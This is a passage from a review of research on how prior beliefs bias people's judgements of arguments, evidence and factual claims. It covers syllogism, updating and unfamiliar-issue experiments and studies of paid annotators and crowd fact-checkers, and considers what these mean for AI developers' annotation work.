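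Training in statistics did not reduce the bias in these studies. Presenting the evidence differently seems more promising. Gustafsson and colleagues showed participants the problem a second time with a written explanation of the calculation, including the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the political bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because people skipped the explanation. In a second experiment, they put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias fell substantially.

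Yu and Opfer tested a different display with 1,000 Americans, replacing each row of the table with a line of fixed length, shaded in two colours to show the proportions. On their first attempt, 56% of people answered correctly with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with guns, so they made the problem easier in general rather than removing political bias in particular. Both results suggest that people rely less on their opinions when the right answer is easy to see. Novel research claims are seldom so easy to display, but evaluators may also have no existing opinion about them to rely on.

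### Belief without politics: syllogisms

Psychologists have a much older way to set belief against logic, using syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An example is "All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since crocodiles also breathe air and are not mammals. Replacing "whales" and "mammals" with invented words keeps the logic the same but leaves readers with no prior belief about the conclusion, which makes the flaw easier to notice.

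Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), summarise the usual findings. People can tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, though imperfectly, and they are more likely to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. It appears even in syllogisms about whales, a subject on which nearly everyone agrees, so a prior belief is enough to cause it without loyalty to a political camp.

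In some studies, people also seem worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, argued that this apparent loss of discrimination is largely due to how researchers measured it, and that belief mainly changes response bias. Researchers had commonly subtracted the share of invalid arguments that people accepted from the share of valid ones they accepted. That difference can shrink even when discrimination stays the same.

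Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1 for every kind of argument. With no bias towards either answer, the reader accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. If believable conclusions lower the reader's threshold for answering "valid" by one unit (c = −1), the reader accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. The difference falls to 24 points, although the reader's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones hasn't changed.

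If Dube and colleagues are right, people judge syllogisms much as they judged the news headlines in Sultan and colleagues' analysis, where a headline's fit with their politics changed what they believed more clearly than how well they told true from false. Both findings suggest that strong prior beliefs shift an evaluator's threshold for accepting a claim rather than impair their judgement. A shifted threshold would be easier to correct, for example by having people with opposite beliefs judge the same item.

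### Everyday arguments about political claims

Evaluators rarely read arguments that are as clearly valid or invalid as syllogisms. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) used arguments like those on social media. Participants first rated how true they found eight political claims about subjects including abortion, gun control, fracking and private prisons. They then read one argument about each claim and rated the argument's quality from extremely bad to extremely good.

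In the first two of the three experiments, the arguments were either good or bad. The good ones drew on an educational website that presents both sides of public debates. The bad ones were fallacies such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. The third experiment split the bad arguments into two types. Some relied on an authority's opinion, such as President Biden's support for abortion rights. Others were self-contradictory, such as the argument that abortion protects lives, that it treats human lives as disposable, and that it should remain legal.

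Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, and arguments for their own side above arguments against it. The largest effect of belief was larger than the largest effect of quality. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) put the ratio in the group's earlier work at about 2.5 to 1 in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*.

That ratio depends on the materials. The experimenters chose how bad the bad arguments would be, and quality would have had a much larger effect if the bad arguments about fracking had been random words. What counts as a bad argument is also debatable, since a relevant expert's endorsement is some evidence. Still, the ratio shows that for arguments of roughly the quality found online, a developer can learn more from a rating about what the annotator believes than about how good the argument is.

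The 152 Americans in the 2024 experiment showed the same preference for congenial arguments, and they also rated self-contradictory arguments above appeals to authority. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, records the experiment as a successful replication. But the experiment adds little independent support, because it comes from the same laboratory as the third experiment and compares the same three types of argument.

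All eight claims were political, so these experiments can't show how people would have rated arguments about something new to them. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) came closer to that question by testing whether people with stronger beliefs were worse at telling good arguments from bad. When they treated the six-point ratings as a continuous scale, they found no evidence that belief changed the difference between ratings of good and bad arguments. When they reduced the same ratings to "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory, discrimination rose with the strength of people's beliefs.

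Deans-Browne and Singmann had expected the opposite. The result would fit the idea that knowledge protects people from misjudging arguments, if those with strong beliefs already knew the standard arguments and could recognise a poor one. However, the study did not measure knowledge, and the result appears under only one of two reasonable analyses. They call the relationship unclear.

### Experiments on changing beliefs

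The experiments with tables and arguments test whether people can see what the evidence supports, while others test whether people change their minds when they should. The Bayesian reply from the last section also matters for this second group, because people with different prior beliefs can reasonably respond differently to the same news.

The economist Michael Thaler avoided this problem in a 2024 experiment. Participants guessed the number behind a political fact, choosing a midpoint that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that their guess was too high or too low, and judged whether the message was true. Because participants considered both equally likely, they should expect a truthful source to say "too high" as often as "too low", and a lying source to do the same. The message therefore gives them no information about its own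 reliability, and their trust in the source should stay at 0.5, like that of the undecided judge in the earlier example.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports that Thaler's participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) describes an earlier version in which people were more likely to call a message true if it favoured their party, but no more likely to do so if it really was true. Their failure to tell true messages from false ones is unsurprising, since the design removes most of what people could use to spot a false message. But a difference in prior beliefs can't explain the partisan leaning, as long as people reported their true midpoints.

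Lilley and Wheaton asked people how much a fact ought to change their minds. They recruited 2,000 Americans and covered nine issues, including climate change, taxes on the richest 1% and racial bias in policing. For each issue, one group learned a relevant fact, such as how many of the last 20 years were among the hottest on record according to NASA. A second group said what they would think if that fact were true. A control group gave their opinions without being told the fact or asked to suppose it was true.

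People in the second group said the fact would noticeably change their opinions, but those who actually learned it held opinions statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap between predicted and actual change was largest for facts that clashed with a person's politics. Answering the hypothetical question first made people more consistent when they later learned the real fact, but only on that exact question. They were just as resistant on a closely related question, and a week later some resistance had returned on the original one.

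The hypothetical answers are the weak point of this comparison. Lilley and Wheaton suspect that people may exaggerate how much a fact would change their opinions because they like to think of themselves as open-minded. The hypothetical group also considered three different values of each fact in turn, which may have encouraged them to give three different answers. The gap therefore shows that people fail to meet the standard they state, but that standard may be too high. A fact about police shootings doesn't settle whether to cut police budgets, so someone who learns the fact and keeps the same opinion about budgets hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

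Little and Nunnari used a standard that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone receives two pieces of information should not affect their conclusion. If learning "my party supports this" makes people read the arguments in a biased way, the endorsement should have more influence when it comes before the arguments, because it can't change how people read arguments they have already finished.

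Little and Nunnari's first study used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Their own party's endorsement strongly influenced people, with more than twice the effect of a reason in favour. People also found reasons more persuasive when these fitted the endorsement or their initial view, which would count as motivated reasoning by the usual test. But the order made no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. People did not remember congenial reasons better either. They seem to have treated their party's position as useful information, as a person might reasonably do on an unfamiliar proposition.

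The second study had no party endorsements. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, and told some of them their side before they read the evidence and others afterwards. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Knowing their randomly assigned side in advance was enough to bias how participants took in the evidence.

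This result weakens the case for expecting fair judgement on new questions. A job that required participants to defend one answer was enough to bias them, even without a long-held conviction or a party cue. An evaluator who has to write a case for one answer before reading the evidence could develop the same bias on a completely new topic.

### Guns and skin cream differ in more than familiarity

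The skin-cream problem is less familiar than gun control, but it also matters less to the people solving it. Kahan and colleagues' theory relies on this second difference. They argue that a private citizen who is wrong about guns is barely affected by the mistake, since one person's opinion doesn't change the law, but someone who disagrees with their friends about guns may lose those friends' trust. Skin cream doesn't carry that social risk. When people answer the two versions differently, the cause could be that they have argued about guns before, or that they have more to lose from one of the answers.

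Expectations differ too. People with average numeracy and moderate politics were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the gun ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban lowered crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants on both sides expected a ban to fail. People can also have expectations about neutral content. When Yu and Opfer asked people beforehand what they thought a new skin cream would do, 57% leaned towards expecting it to make rashes worse.

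Yu and Opfer found no sign that numeracy increased bias when they grouped participants by political identity. When they grouped participants by their prior expectations, numeracy did increase bias, on the skin cream question as well as the gun control one. This analysis was unplanned, and political identity was only weakly related to beliefs about gun control in their sample, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it suggests that people can have prior beliefs about a question even when it is new to them and has no political meaning.

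Two kinds of content would help to separate these causes. The first is a subject that people know well and don't fight about, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, which Kahan and colleagues give as an example of a fact that never became political. If people reason as well about antibiotics as about an unknown cream, then familiarity alone doesn't reduce accuracy. The second is a subject that is new to people but affects something they care about, as in Kunda's experiment on caffeine and a disease of women. If people reasoned less accurately there, that would suggest the stakes are the cause.

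Even with those additions, the table task would leave out the main disadvantage of being new to a subject. The table's four numbers are all a participant needs, so participants don't have to know anything about the skin cream. But someone reviewing an unfamiliar research result has to know which comparison the researchers should have made and which missing figure to ask for.

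## Studies of issues people know little about

The skin-cream problem was new to the people who solved it, but it was not a public issue on which they might have taken a side. To test whether prior-belief bias fades on unfamiliar issues, researchers need real public questions that most people have not thought much about. They also need a comparison with well-known issues, and the standard one is *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006).

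### Bias on two well-known issues

Taber and Lodge ran two similar experiments with 126 and 136 students in introductory politics courses. Each student rated the strength of eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four for each side, on a scale from 0 to 100. The arguments came from parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even though the researchers repeatedly asked them to be objective.

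The table shows the size of this bias. Taber and Lodge scored each student's opinion from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and scored the balance of the student's ratings the same way. The figures show how far the ratings shift as opinion moves from 0 to 1, so zero means no bias. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Students | Affirmative action, first experiment | Affirmative action, second | Gun control, first | Gun control, second |
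|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Least politically knowledgeable third | −0.23* | 0.26* | 0.69 | 0.10* |
| Most politically knowledgeable third | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Third with the weakest feelings | 0.08* | 0.05* | 0.48 | 0.26* |
| Third with the strongest feelings | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

On affirmative action, only students with strong feelings or a good knowledge of politics were clearly biased. The pattern was much weaker for gun control. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students were about as biased as the most knowledgeable, and strength of feeling made no significant difference in either experiment. Each of these groups had only 17 to 24 students, so the individual figures are rough.

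The knowledge test also covered general politics, with questions such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. Someone who can't answer that may still have heard people argue about guns for years, so the students with low scores were not necessarily new to the issue.

Reading times fit Edwards and Smith's idea that people need a stock of objections before they can scrutinise an unwelcome argument. Knowledgeable students and those with strong feelings spent 4 to 7 seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with. Students with little knowledge and weak feelings spent longer on arguments they agreed with.

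A follow-up three years later, *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, expanded to eight issues, some of them local. People were again biased towards their own side, and their political knowledge and the strength of their attitudes again affected how biased they were. Changing the format of the arguments made no difference.

Apparent bias in these experiments could partly reflect a difference in values. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, points to an argument against gun control that Taber and Lodge used, which was that the number of young children killed in handgun accidents (fewer than 15) is minuscule. A supporter of gun control might reject that argument simply because they care more about those children than about the right to bear arms.

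### Five less contentious issues

In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) tested whether the bias persists on less prominent, less heated issues: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, standardised testing in schools, and the gold standard, which ties a currency's value to gold. They recruited 3,001 Americans online and gave each person one issue.

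Participants first read a short neutral description of an issue and rated how much they had already known about it. They then chose to support or oppose a position, such as allowing fracking in the United States, and said whether any reason had influenced their choice. Next, they read eight reasons for their own side, eight reasons against it, or all sixteen. They rated each reason from 1 (worst possible) to 9 (best possible) and said whether they had considered it before. Finally, they chose a side again.

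Of the 1,000 people who read both sets of reasons, 915 kept their original position. Stanley and colleagues gave each of them a difference score:

D = average rating of reasons to support − average rating of reasons to oppose

D can run from −8 to 8. The measure of bias is the gap between the two camps:

gap = average D of initial supporters − average D of initial opponents

The gap was 3.58, which means that on average each camp favoured its own reasons by about 1.8 points on a nine-point scale. For example, if supporters rate the reasons to support at 6.8 and the reasons to oppose at 5.0, their D is 1.8. If opponents do the reverse, their D is −1.8, and the gap is 3.6. The gap doesn't depend on which side has the better reasons overall. If everyone rates the reasons to support one point higher, D rises by one point in both camps and the gap stays the same.

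People who read only one side's reasons showed a bias of the same size. Among those who kept their position, people who read reasons for it gave ratings 1.78 points higher than people who read reasons against it. The bias therefore doesn't depend on seeing both sides' reasons together.

Some participants might have weighed the same reasons before the experiment and reached a sensible conclusion. If so, rating their own side's reasons higher would not be bias. Stanley and colleagues tried to rule this out. When they adjusted for prior knowledge and for how many of the reasons were new to the participant, the gap fell only to 3.12. Among the 234 people who said that no reason had influenced their first choice, the gap was still 2.83.

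The table breaks these results down by issue. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, and the last one includes people who read only one side.

| Issue | Gap | Gap after adjustment | Gap among those who chose without a reason | Share of keepers who chose without a reason | Share of all participants who changed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking | 3.34 | 2.51 | 1.74 | 20% | 11% |
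| Animal testing | 3.45 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 18% | 7% |
| Drone strikes | 3.47 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 27% | 5% |
| Gold standard | 2.91 | 2.70 | 1.93 | 42% | 18% |
| Standardised testing | 4.58 | 3.99 | 4.63 | 22% | 8% |
| All five | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.83 | 26% | 10% |

The gold standard is probably the closest of the five issues to a new one, since far more people chose a side on it without having a reason. It also had the smallest gap and the most changes of position. Its gap is clearly smaller than the one for standardised testing, which most Americans have experienced themselves, but too close to those for fracking, animal testing and drone strikes to be sure of a difference. Unfamiliarity seems to have made people more willing to change sides, but to have done little to even out the ratings of those who didn't.

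Stanley and colleagues did not include a heavily contested issue such as gun control, so their study can't directly show whether the bias was smaller than usual. A crude comparison with the death penalty experiments suggests that it wasn't. The gap between the camps, calculated the same way each time, was 34% of the rating scale's width for Lord and colleagues' students in 1979 and 39% in Guess and Coppock's repeat. It was 45% for Stanley and colleagues' five issues, and 36% for the gold standard alone. However, the materials were very different, since people in the death penalty experiments rated whole studies rather than single reasons. Stanley and colleagues' figure also leaves out everyone who changed their mind.

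### How much of the gap is bias?

Leaving out the people who switched sides exaggerates the bias slightly, because anyone who found the other side's reasons better was likely to switch. Only 85 of the 1,000 people who read both sides switched. Their gap was 0.40, which is not distinguishable from zero, and including them would lower the overall gap from about 3.6 to about 3.3.

The same selection is a bigger problem for another of the study's findings. People who kept their position after reading both sides became more confident in it, by 0.36 points on a nine-point scale, and the rise was largest for the gold standard (0.62). Stanley and colleagues interpret this as polarisation, but confidence should rise in this group even if everyone reasons perfectly. Under Bayes' rule, people's expected change in belief is zero, but those whose confidence fell furthest will have switched sides, so the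 average change among those who remain is positive.

The gap of 3.12 after adjusting for prior knowledge also doesn't show how far apart the camps are among people who knew nothing about the issue. In the model that Stanley and colleagues describe, knowledge can shift everyone's ratings towards one side, but not widen or narrow the gap between the camps. It would be more informative to calculate the gap separately for people who rated their knowledge at 1 or 2 and people who rated it at 8 or 9.

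The result for people who chose without a reason is better evidence, but Kim's point about values applies to it too. Someone who cares a great deal about animals may immediately dislike animal testing and then find reasons about animal suffering convincing. Their first choice and their ratings would both come from that concern, so the choice wouldn't have biased the ratings. Researchers could separate the effect of holding a position from the effect of values by assigning people to a side at random, as Little and Nunnari did with their ballot propositions. Their result shows that a position can bias people even when it doesn't reflect their values. It remains unclear how much of the 3.58 comes from this kind of bias.

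These issues were also little known rather than new. Most participants had probably heard of drone strikes, and an impression can influence people even after they forget where it came from. As with all ratings of this kind, the gap doesn't show which camp was mistaken.

Even so, the study by Stanley and colleagues is a serious problem for the idea that evaluators are neutral on issues they have barely considered. Edwards and Smith found no significant bias on the two issues they thought their students knew least about. With a far larger sample, Stanley and colleagues found a clear bias on all five issues they tested, including among people who had picked a side only minutes earlier and couldn't give a reason for their choice.

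### New technologies

Emerging technologies come closer to being new topics. *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (Druckman and Bolsen, 2009) compared opinions about genetically modified food with opinions about carbon nanotubes, tiny structures that can help turn sunlight into electricity. In surveys from the time, 49% of Americans had heard nothing about nanotubes, and 25% had heard nothing about genetically modified food.

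On election day in 2008, Druckman and Bolsen's student pollsters surveyed 621 voters in and around the northern suburbs of Chicago. Everyone read a short description of each technology. Most also read one or two statements, either arguments without facts or claims based on a specific fact. One argument in favour of nanotubes was that energy costs mattered most, and the factual version was that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells. The argument against them was about health risks, and the factual version cited a study of mice.

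People's opinions shifted toward whatever they read, but statements with facts persuaded them no more than statements without facts. The largest difference was for the health risks of nanotubes, where one version lowered support by about 19% and the other by about 16%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When people read one statement on each side, the effects cancelled out, even if only one statement contained a fact.

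This might mean that newcomers can't tell evidence from assertion, which would be poor discrimination rather than bias towards one side. The study's design makes this less certain. Druckman and Bolsen had pretested the statements and chosen ones that people found strong, with or without facts. The arguments without facts included the claim that most people agreed about what mattered, which is a reason to take them seriously. People also reacted in the same way to genetically modified food, which was much more familiar.

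Values influenced these first opinions. People with a more individualistic outlook, and those who thought the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights, supported both technologies more strongly. Druckman and Bolsen had expected this from the work of Kahan and colleagues, who argue that people judge the risks of a technology by whether regulating it would suit their view of society. Druckman and Bolsen also cite that group's experiments on nanotechnology as evidence that people read even balanced information as favouring the side they already lean towards.

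Ten days later, Druckman and Bolsen sent the same voters three short descriptions of research on each technology. One favoured it, one counted against it and one was neutral. The voters, many of whom had known nothing about nanotubes two weeks before, were biased by the opinions they had given on election day when they judged this evidence.

The voters knew that a follow-up was coming, which Druckman and Bolsen intended to make them form firmer opinions. Most people who read a paragraph about nanotubes probably don't think about it again, but a paid evaluator who expects to judge more claims on the same subject is in much the same position as these voters. If evaluators stay neutral only until their first verdict, a subject will be new to them for a very short part of their work.

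### When a new issue joins an old dispute

Only some controversial issues divide people along political or religious lines. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used this difference to study the effect of education. They analysed answers from the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults.

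| Topic | Did liberals and conservatives differ? | Was the difference larger among people with more education or scientific knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No |

The topics in the last two rows differ in how well people knew them. Many people had never heard of nanotechnology, while genetically modified food had been in shops and in the news for years. Yet more educated people weren't more divided on either topic. Neither had become part of a wider political conflict, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't make informed people more partisan, and that they also need to know which side people like them are on. Drummond and Fischhoff offer this as a possible explanation, since educated people are more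 likely to notice when their party or church takes a position.

Religion slightly complicates the nanotechnology result, because people who described their religion as fundamentalist were less favourable to the technology. Education didn't widen this difference, though. The survey measured what people believed, not how they judged evidence, and it can't show that education caused the larger differences. The climate result rests on only 141 people. Still, the contrast helps make sense of Druckman and Bolsen's findings. People's values can influence their first impression of a technology well before their party has a view on it, but differences that grow with education seem to appear later.

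COVID-19 is a recent example of how quickly a new issue can become contested. Nobody had an opinion about the disease before the end of 2019, and by the spring of 2020 Democrats in the United States were more worried about it than Republicans. Some of this difference may have been reasonable, because several of the worst early outbreaks were in large cities, where more Democrats live. But people could also take a side without knowing any virology, based on what they already thought about government restrictions or the president.

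*Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) reports an experiment on 12,960 people drawn from a representative American sample. The researchers made either an economic or a cultural conflict more prominent to participants, without giving them any news. Existing disagreement on a range of political issues rose by between 8% and 35%. The experiment didn't test a completely new issue, but it suggests that a new disease could divide people as soon as they connect it with an old conflict, before they have learned anything about it.

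COVID-19 seems to have split people into political camps within months, but those people still seem to have been open to evidence about the disease. In *The Fairest Test*, the political scientist Yamil Velez recalls studying COVID-19 misinformation with two colleagues in the United States and abroad. To his surprise, beliefs often moved in the direction of the evidence, even among sceptics. The pandemic is hard to interpret further as a natural experiment because the science, the policies and the number of deaths were all changing at the same time.

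### Hostility on familiar issues

Velez had trained in the tradition of Taber and Lodge, and wondered whether people had been open to evidence about COVID-19 only because they didn't care enough about their beliefs on it. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) tested this by asking people which political issues mattered most to them, then having the language model GPT-3 write arguments aimed at each person's own position. Participants knew these issues well, and if strong convictions are enough to make people resist evidence, they should have resisted it here.

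People's attitudes became more extreme only when the arguments were abusive. In the first two experiments, people read a mixture of short, neutral arguments for and against their position, and in the third they read a paragraph that disagreed with them. Their attitudes didn't become more extreme in any of the three, and in two they became weaker or less certain. In the fourth, the model attacked people's positions harshly, and their attitudes became more extreme. The fifth compared a milder argument with a harsh one. The milder argument made people less inclined to defend their view, while the harsh one made their view more extreme.

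Kim found a similar pattern on a single familiar issue, the American health care law Obamacare. In the first of two experiments, 1,514 people read an article arguing that the law was raising or lowering health costs, or an unrelated article. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the evidence, whichever party it suited. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence, but it didn't make them more partisan. People also forgot welcome facts as readily as unwelcome ones over the next five months.

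The second experiment, with 4,506 people, also varied hostility. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote about what they disliked in their own party, and others about why they preferred it to the other party. The articles were either civil or contained insults, such as calling politicians idiotic. The table shows how many percentage points people's attitudes moved towards the evidence.

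| Setting | Evidence that suited the reader's party | Evidence that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Calm (civil article, after criticising their own party) | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile (insults, party loyalty or both) | 7 | 3 |

The same article brought the parties about 2 points closer together in the calm setting and pushed them about 5 points further apart in the hostile ones. Kim assigned people to these settings at random, so differences in their values or knowledge can't explain the result, though they might in Taber and Lodge's experiments. People in the first experiment moved in much the same way without criticising their own party, so the result doesn't seem to depend on that exercise having made people unusually open-minded.

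Kim suggests that hostility could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Taber and Lodge chose heated arguments because they believed tamer ones had failed to provoke people in previous research. Some of the bias that researchers have attributed to contested topics may therefore come from the way people usually argue about them. An annotator might judge a chatbot's polite answer about gun control more fairly than a campaign group's leaflet.

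That hope needs some caution, because Kim's study and Velez and Liu's study measured changes of opinion, while annotators mostly supply ratings. In Bardolph and Coulson's experiment, people gave higher ratings to arguments for their own side but still shifted their opinions in the direction of the evidence. The voters in Druckman and Bolsen's study were biased even though they were judging short summaries of research rather than insults. A calm tone may keep people open to changing their minds without making their ratings even-handed.

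These experiments also don't show that familiarity is irrelevant. Obamacare was familiar to everyone in Kim's studies, and Velez and Liu chose issues that people already cared about, so neither could compare familiar issues with new ones. Finding out whether insults also harden the views of people who have only just heard of an issue would require an experiment that varied both tone and familiarity. Stanley and colleagues propose another change, not asking people for their position before they have read the reasons. People would then have no earlier answer to defend, and the change would be easy to test on new topics.

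## Evidence from annotators and crowd fact-checkers

The experiments described so far tested how people react to arguments and evidence. Annotators and crowd fact-checkers judge material to produce labels that somebody needs, usually for pay and under written instructions. Their records show how much prior belief affects their judgments under working conditions, and how well people judge claims only a few days old.

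### How far politics moves a label

In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) paid 398 Americans to label 2,050 statements from news articles as agreeing with the view that global warming is a serious concern, disagreeing with it or neutral. Although global warming sharply divides Americans, the annotators' politics had little effect on their labels. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree". If 40% of the others chose that label for a statement, about 42% of Republicans would.

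Republicans did not favour their own side's claims. Luo and colleagues had expected people who doubt global warming to think statements exaggerated the threat, and so to label them more readily as expressing concern.

Partisan differences are clearer when annotators judge whether a claim is true. For *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020) asked crowd workers to rate politicians' statements that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. Workers tended to trust statements that matched their beliefs, even when the experts had marked them false. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) reports that workers who voted Republican rated Republican politicians' statements as truer than Democratic voters did, whatever PolitiFact's verdict. Democratic voters similarly favoured Democratic politicians' statements. In signal detection terms,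 this pattern looks like a response bias.

Strong opinions can affect narrower tasks too. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked crowd workers to detect biased wording and found that those with strong opinions on a topic tended to give biased labels. Experienced workers also failed to set their opinions aside.

Shared opinions mattered much more on debate.org, a website where two users argued opposite sides of a question and readers voted. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) took debates between a liberal and a conservative and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points.

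| Information used for the prediction | Correct in politics debates | Correct in debates on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Which side usually wins | 51% | 52% |
| The debaters' language | 60% | 57% |
| How far the voter's opinions matched each debater's | 80% | 74% |
| The best combination | 82% | 75% |

Shared opinions predicted votes slightly less well across all topics, which included music and health as well as politics. They still predicted far better than language did, so the effect isn't limited to political debates.

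This comparison probably understates how much the arguments mattered. Durmus and Cardie measured language through features such as length, politeness and rhetorical questions, which can't show whether an argument is sound. A prediction based on language is also the same for every voter in a debate, so even a perfect measure of language could have predicted only about 75% of the votes. Among voters who changed their minds in debates about religion, whether a voter and a debater shared a religious outlook predicted who had persuaded the voter 65% of the time, and two simple language features did equally well.

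### Why some annotators look less partisan

Laboratory effects are often much larger than the one Luo and colleagues found. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments on everyday arguments, for example, people's beliefs affected their ratings more than the quality of the arguments did.

The wording of the question probably explains much of this difference. Someone who thinks global warming is harmless can still see that a statement calls it dangerous. Keeping one's own view out of the answer is harder when judging whether a statement is true, and harder still when deciding who argued better. AI developers often ask annotators which of two answers is better, which is more like the debate vote than the global warming task.

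Annotators' ratings also depend on their instructions. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans different definitions of bias and asked them to rate news articles on a six-point scale. Changing the definition moved the average rating for biased language by up to 0.8 points. Annotators' political orientation had an effect of less than 0.1 points on every kind of bias tested. However, the articles came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, so if each side saw more bias in the other's articles, those differences could cancel out in the average.

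The same problem affects the global warming labels. A single figure for Republicans shows whether they chose "agree" more often overall, but larger differences in opposite directions on particular statements could offset each other in that figure. Laboratory studies usually test for these statement-level differences.

Pay may encourage care, but it doesn't remove the bias, since the paid crowd workers who rated politicians' statements were clearly influenced by their own politics. None of these studies compared paid and unpaid people on the same task, so the effect of pay is unknown.

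### Fresh claims and established ones

A crowd can match experts on an old claim just by finding the experts' answer. In La Barbera and colleagues' study, about 73% of workers used PolitiFact's own website as a source. Even when researchers hide the original verdict, other evidence about older statements is often already online, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking.

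In *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge 60 statements about COVID-19 at the start of May 2020. The statements dated from February to early April of that year. The workers used a search engine that left out PolitiFact, whose ratings served as the right answers. Ten workers rated each statement on PolitiFact's six-level scale, which runs from "pants on fire" to "true".

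The workers' average ratings rose with PolitiFact's but didn't reliably separate neighbouring levels. When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into three, the averages distinguished all three. Individuals were much less accurate. Of the 100 workers, 56 matched PolitiFact's exact level on only one or two of their six statements, and 12 matched it on none. Workers' politics made little difference to their accuracy. On a measure of closeness to PolitiFact's ratings, where higher is better, the very conservative workers, of whom there were only nine, scored 0.46, and the other groups scored 0.50 or 0.51.

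These statements were recent, but fact-checkers had already examined them. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a longer study of the same task, reports that Snopes, another fact-checking site, supplied about 12% of the pages that workers cited as evidence, more than any other site. The researchers also repeated the task with 100 new workers in each of June, July and August. The July and August crowds matched PolitiFact less well than the earlier ones, although the researchers thought it intuitive that workers would do better as more information appeared.

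The reason is unclear. More people failed the quality checks in July, so that group of workers may have been less careful. Evidence about a photograph or rumour from March may also have become harder to find. Whatever the cause, a claim doesn't necessarily become easier to judge as it gets older.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (*Moderating with the Mob*, 2021) tested much newer articles. Each day for 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of unreliable news sites (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither). About 90 ordinary Americans and a small group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had published a verdict. The professionals' most common answer counted as the truth.

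The crowds did worse than a single professional fact-checker. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* reports that crowds using simple rules such as a majority vote matched the professionals' verdict less than 63% of the time, except for crowds made up only of people who knew a lot about politics, which reached 64%. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer among the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Machine learning raised two kinds of crowd to 68%, close to the professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles used in that test.

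Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, got better results with older articles. They used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly needing a fact-check, many of them months or years old. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles from the headline and opening lines alone or with the publisher's name added. With the publisher's name shown, the average rating from 22 or more people correlated at about 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average.

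That comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less erratic than a single rating and so easier to predict. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that the crowd was slightly worse than another fact-checker at predicting one fact-checker's rating. That was still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article.

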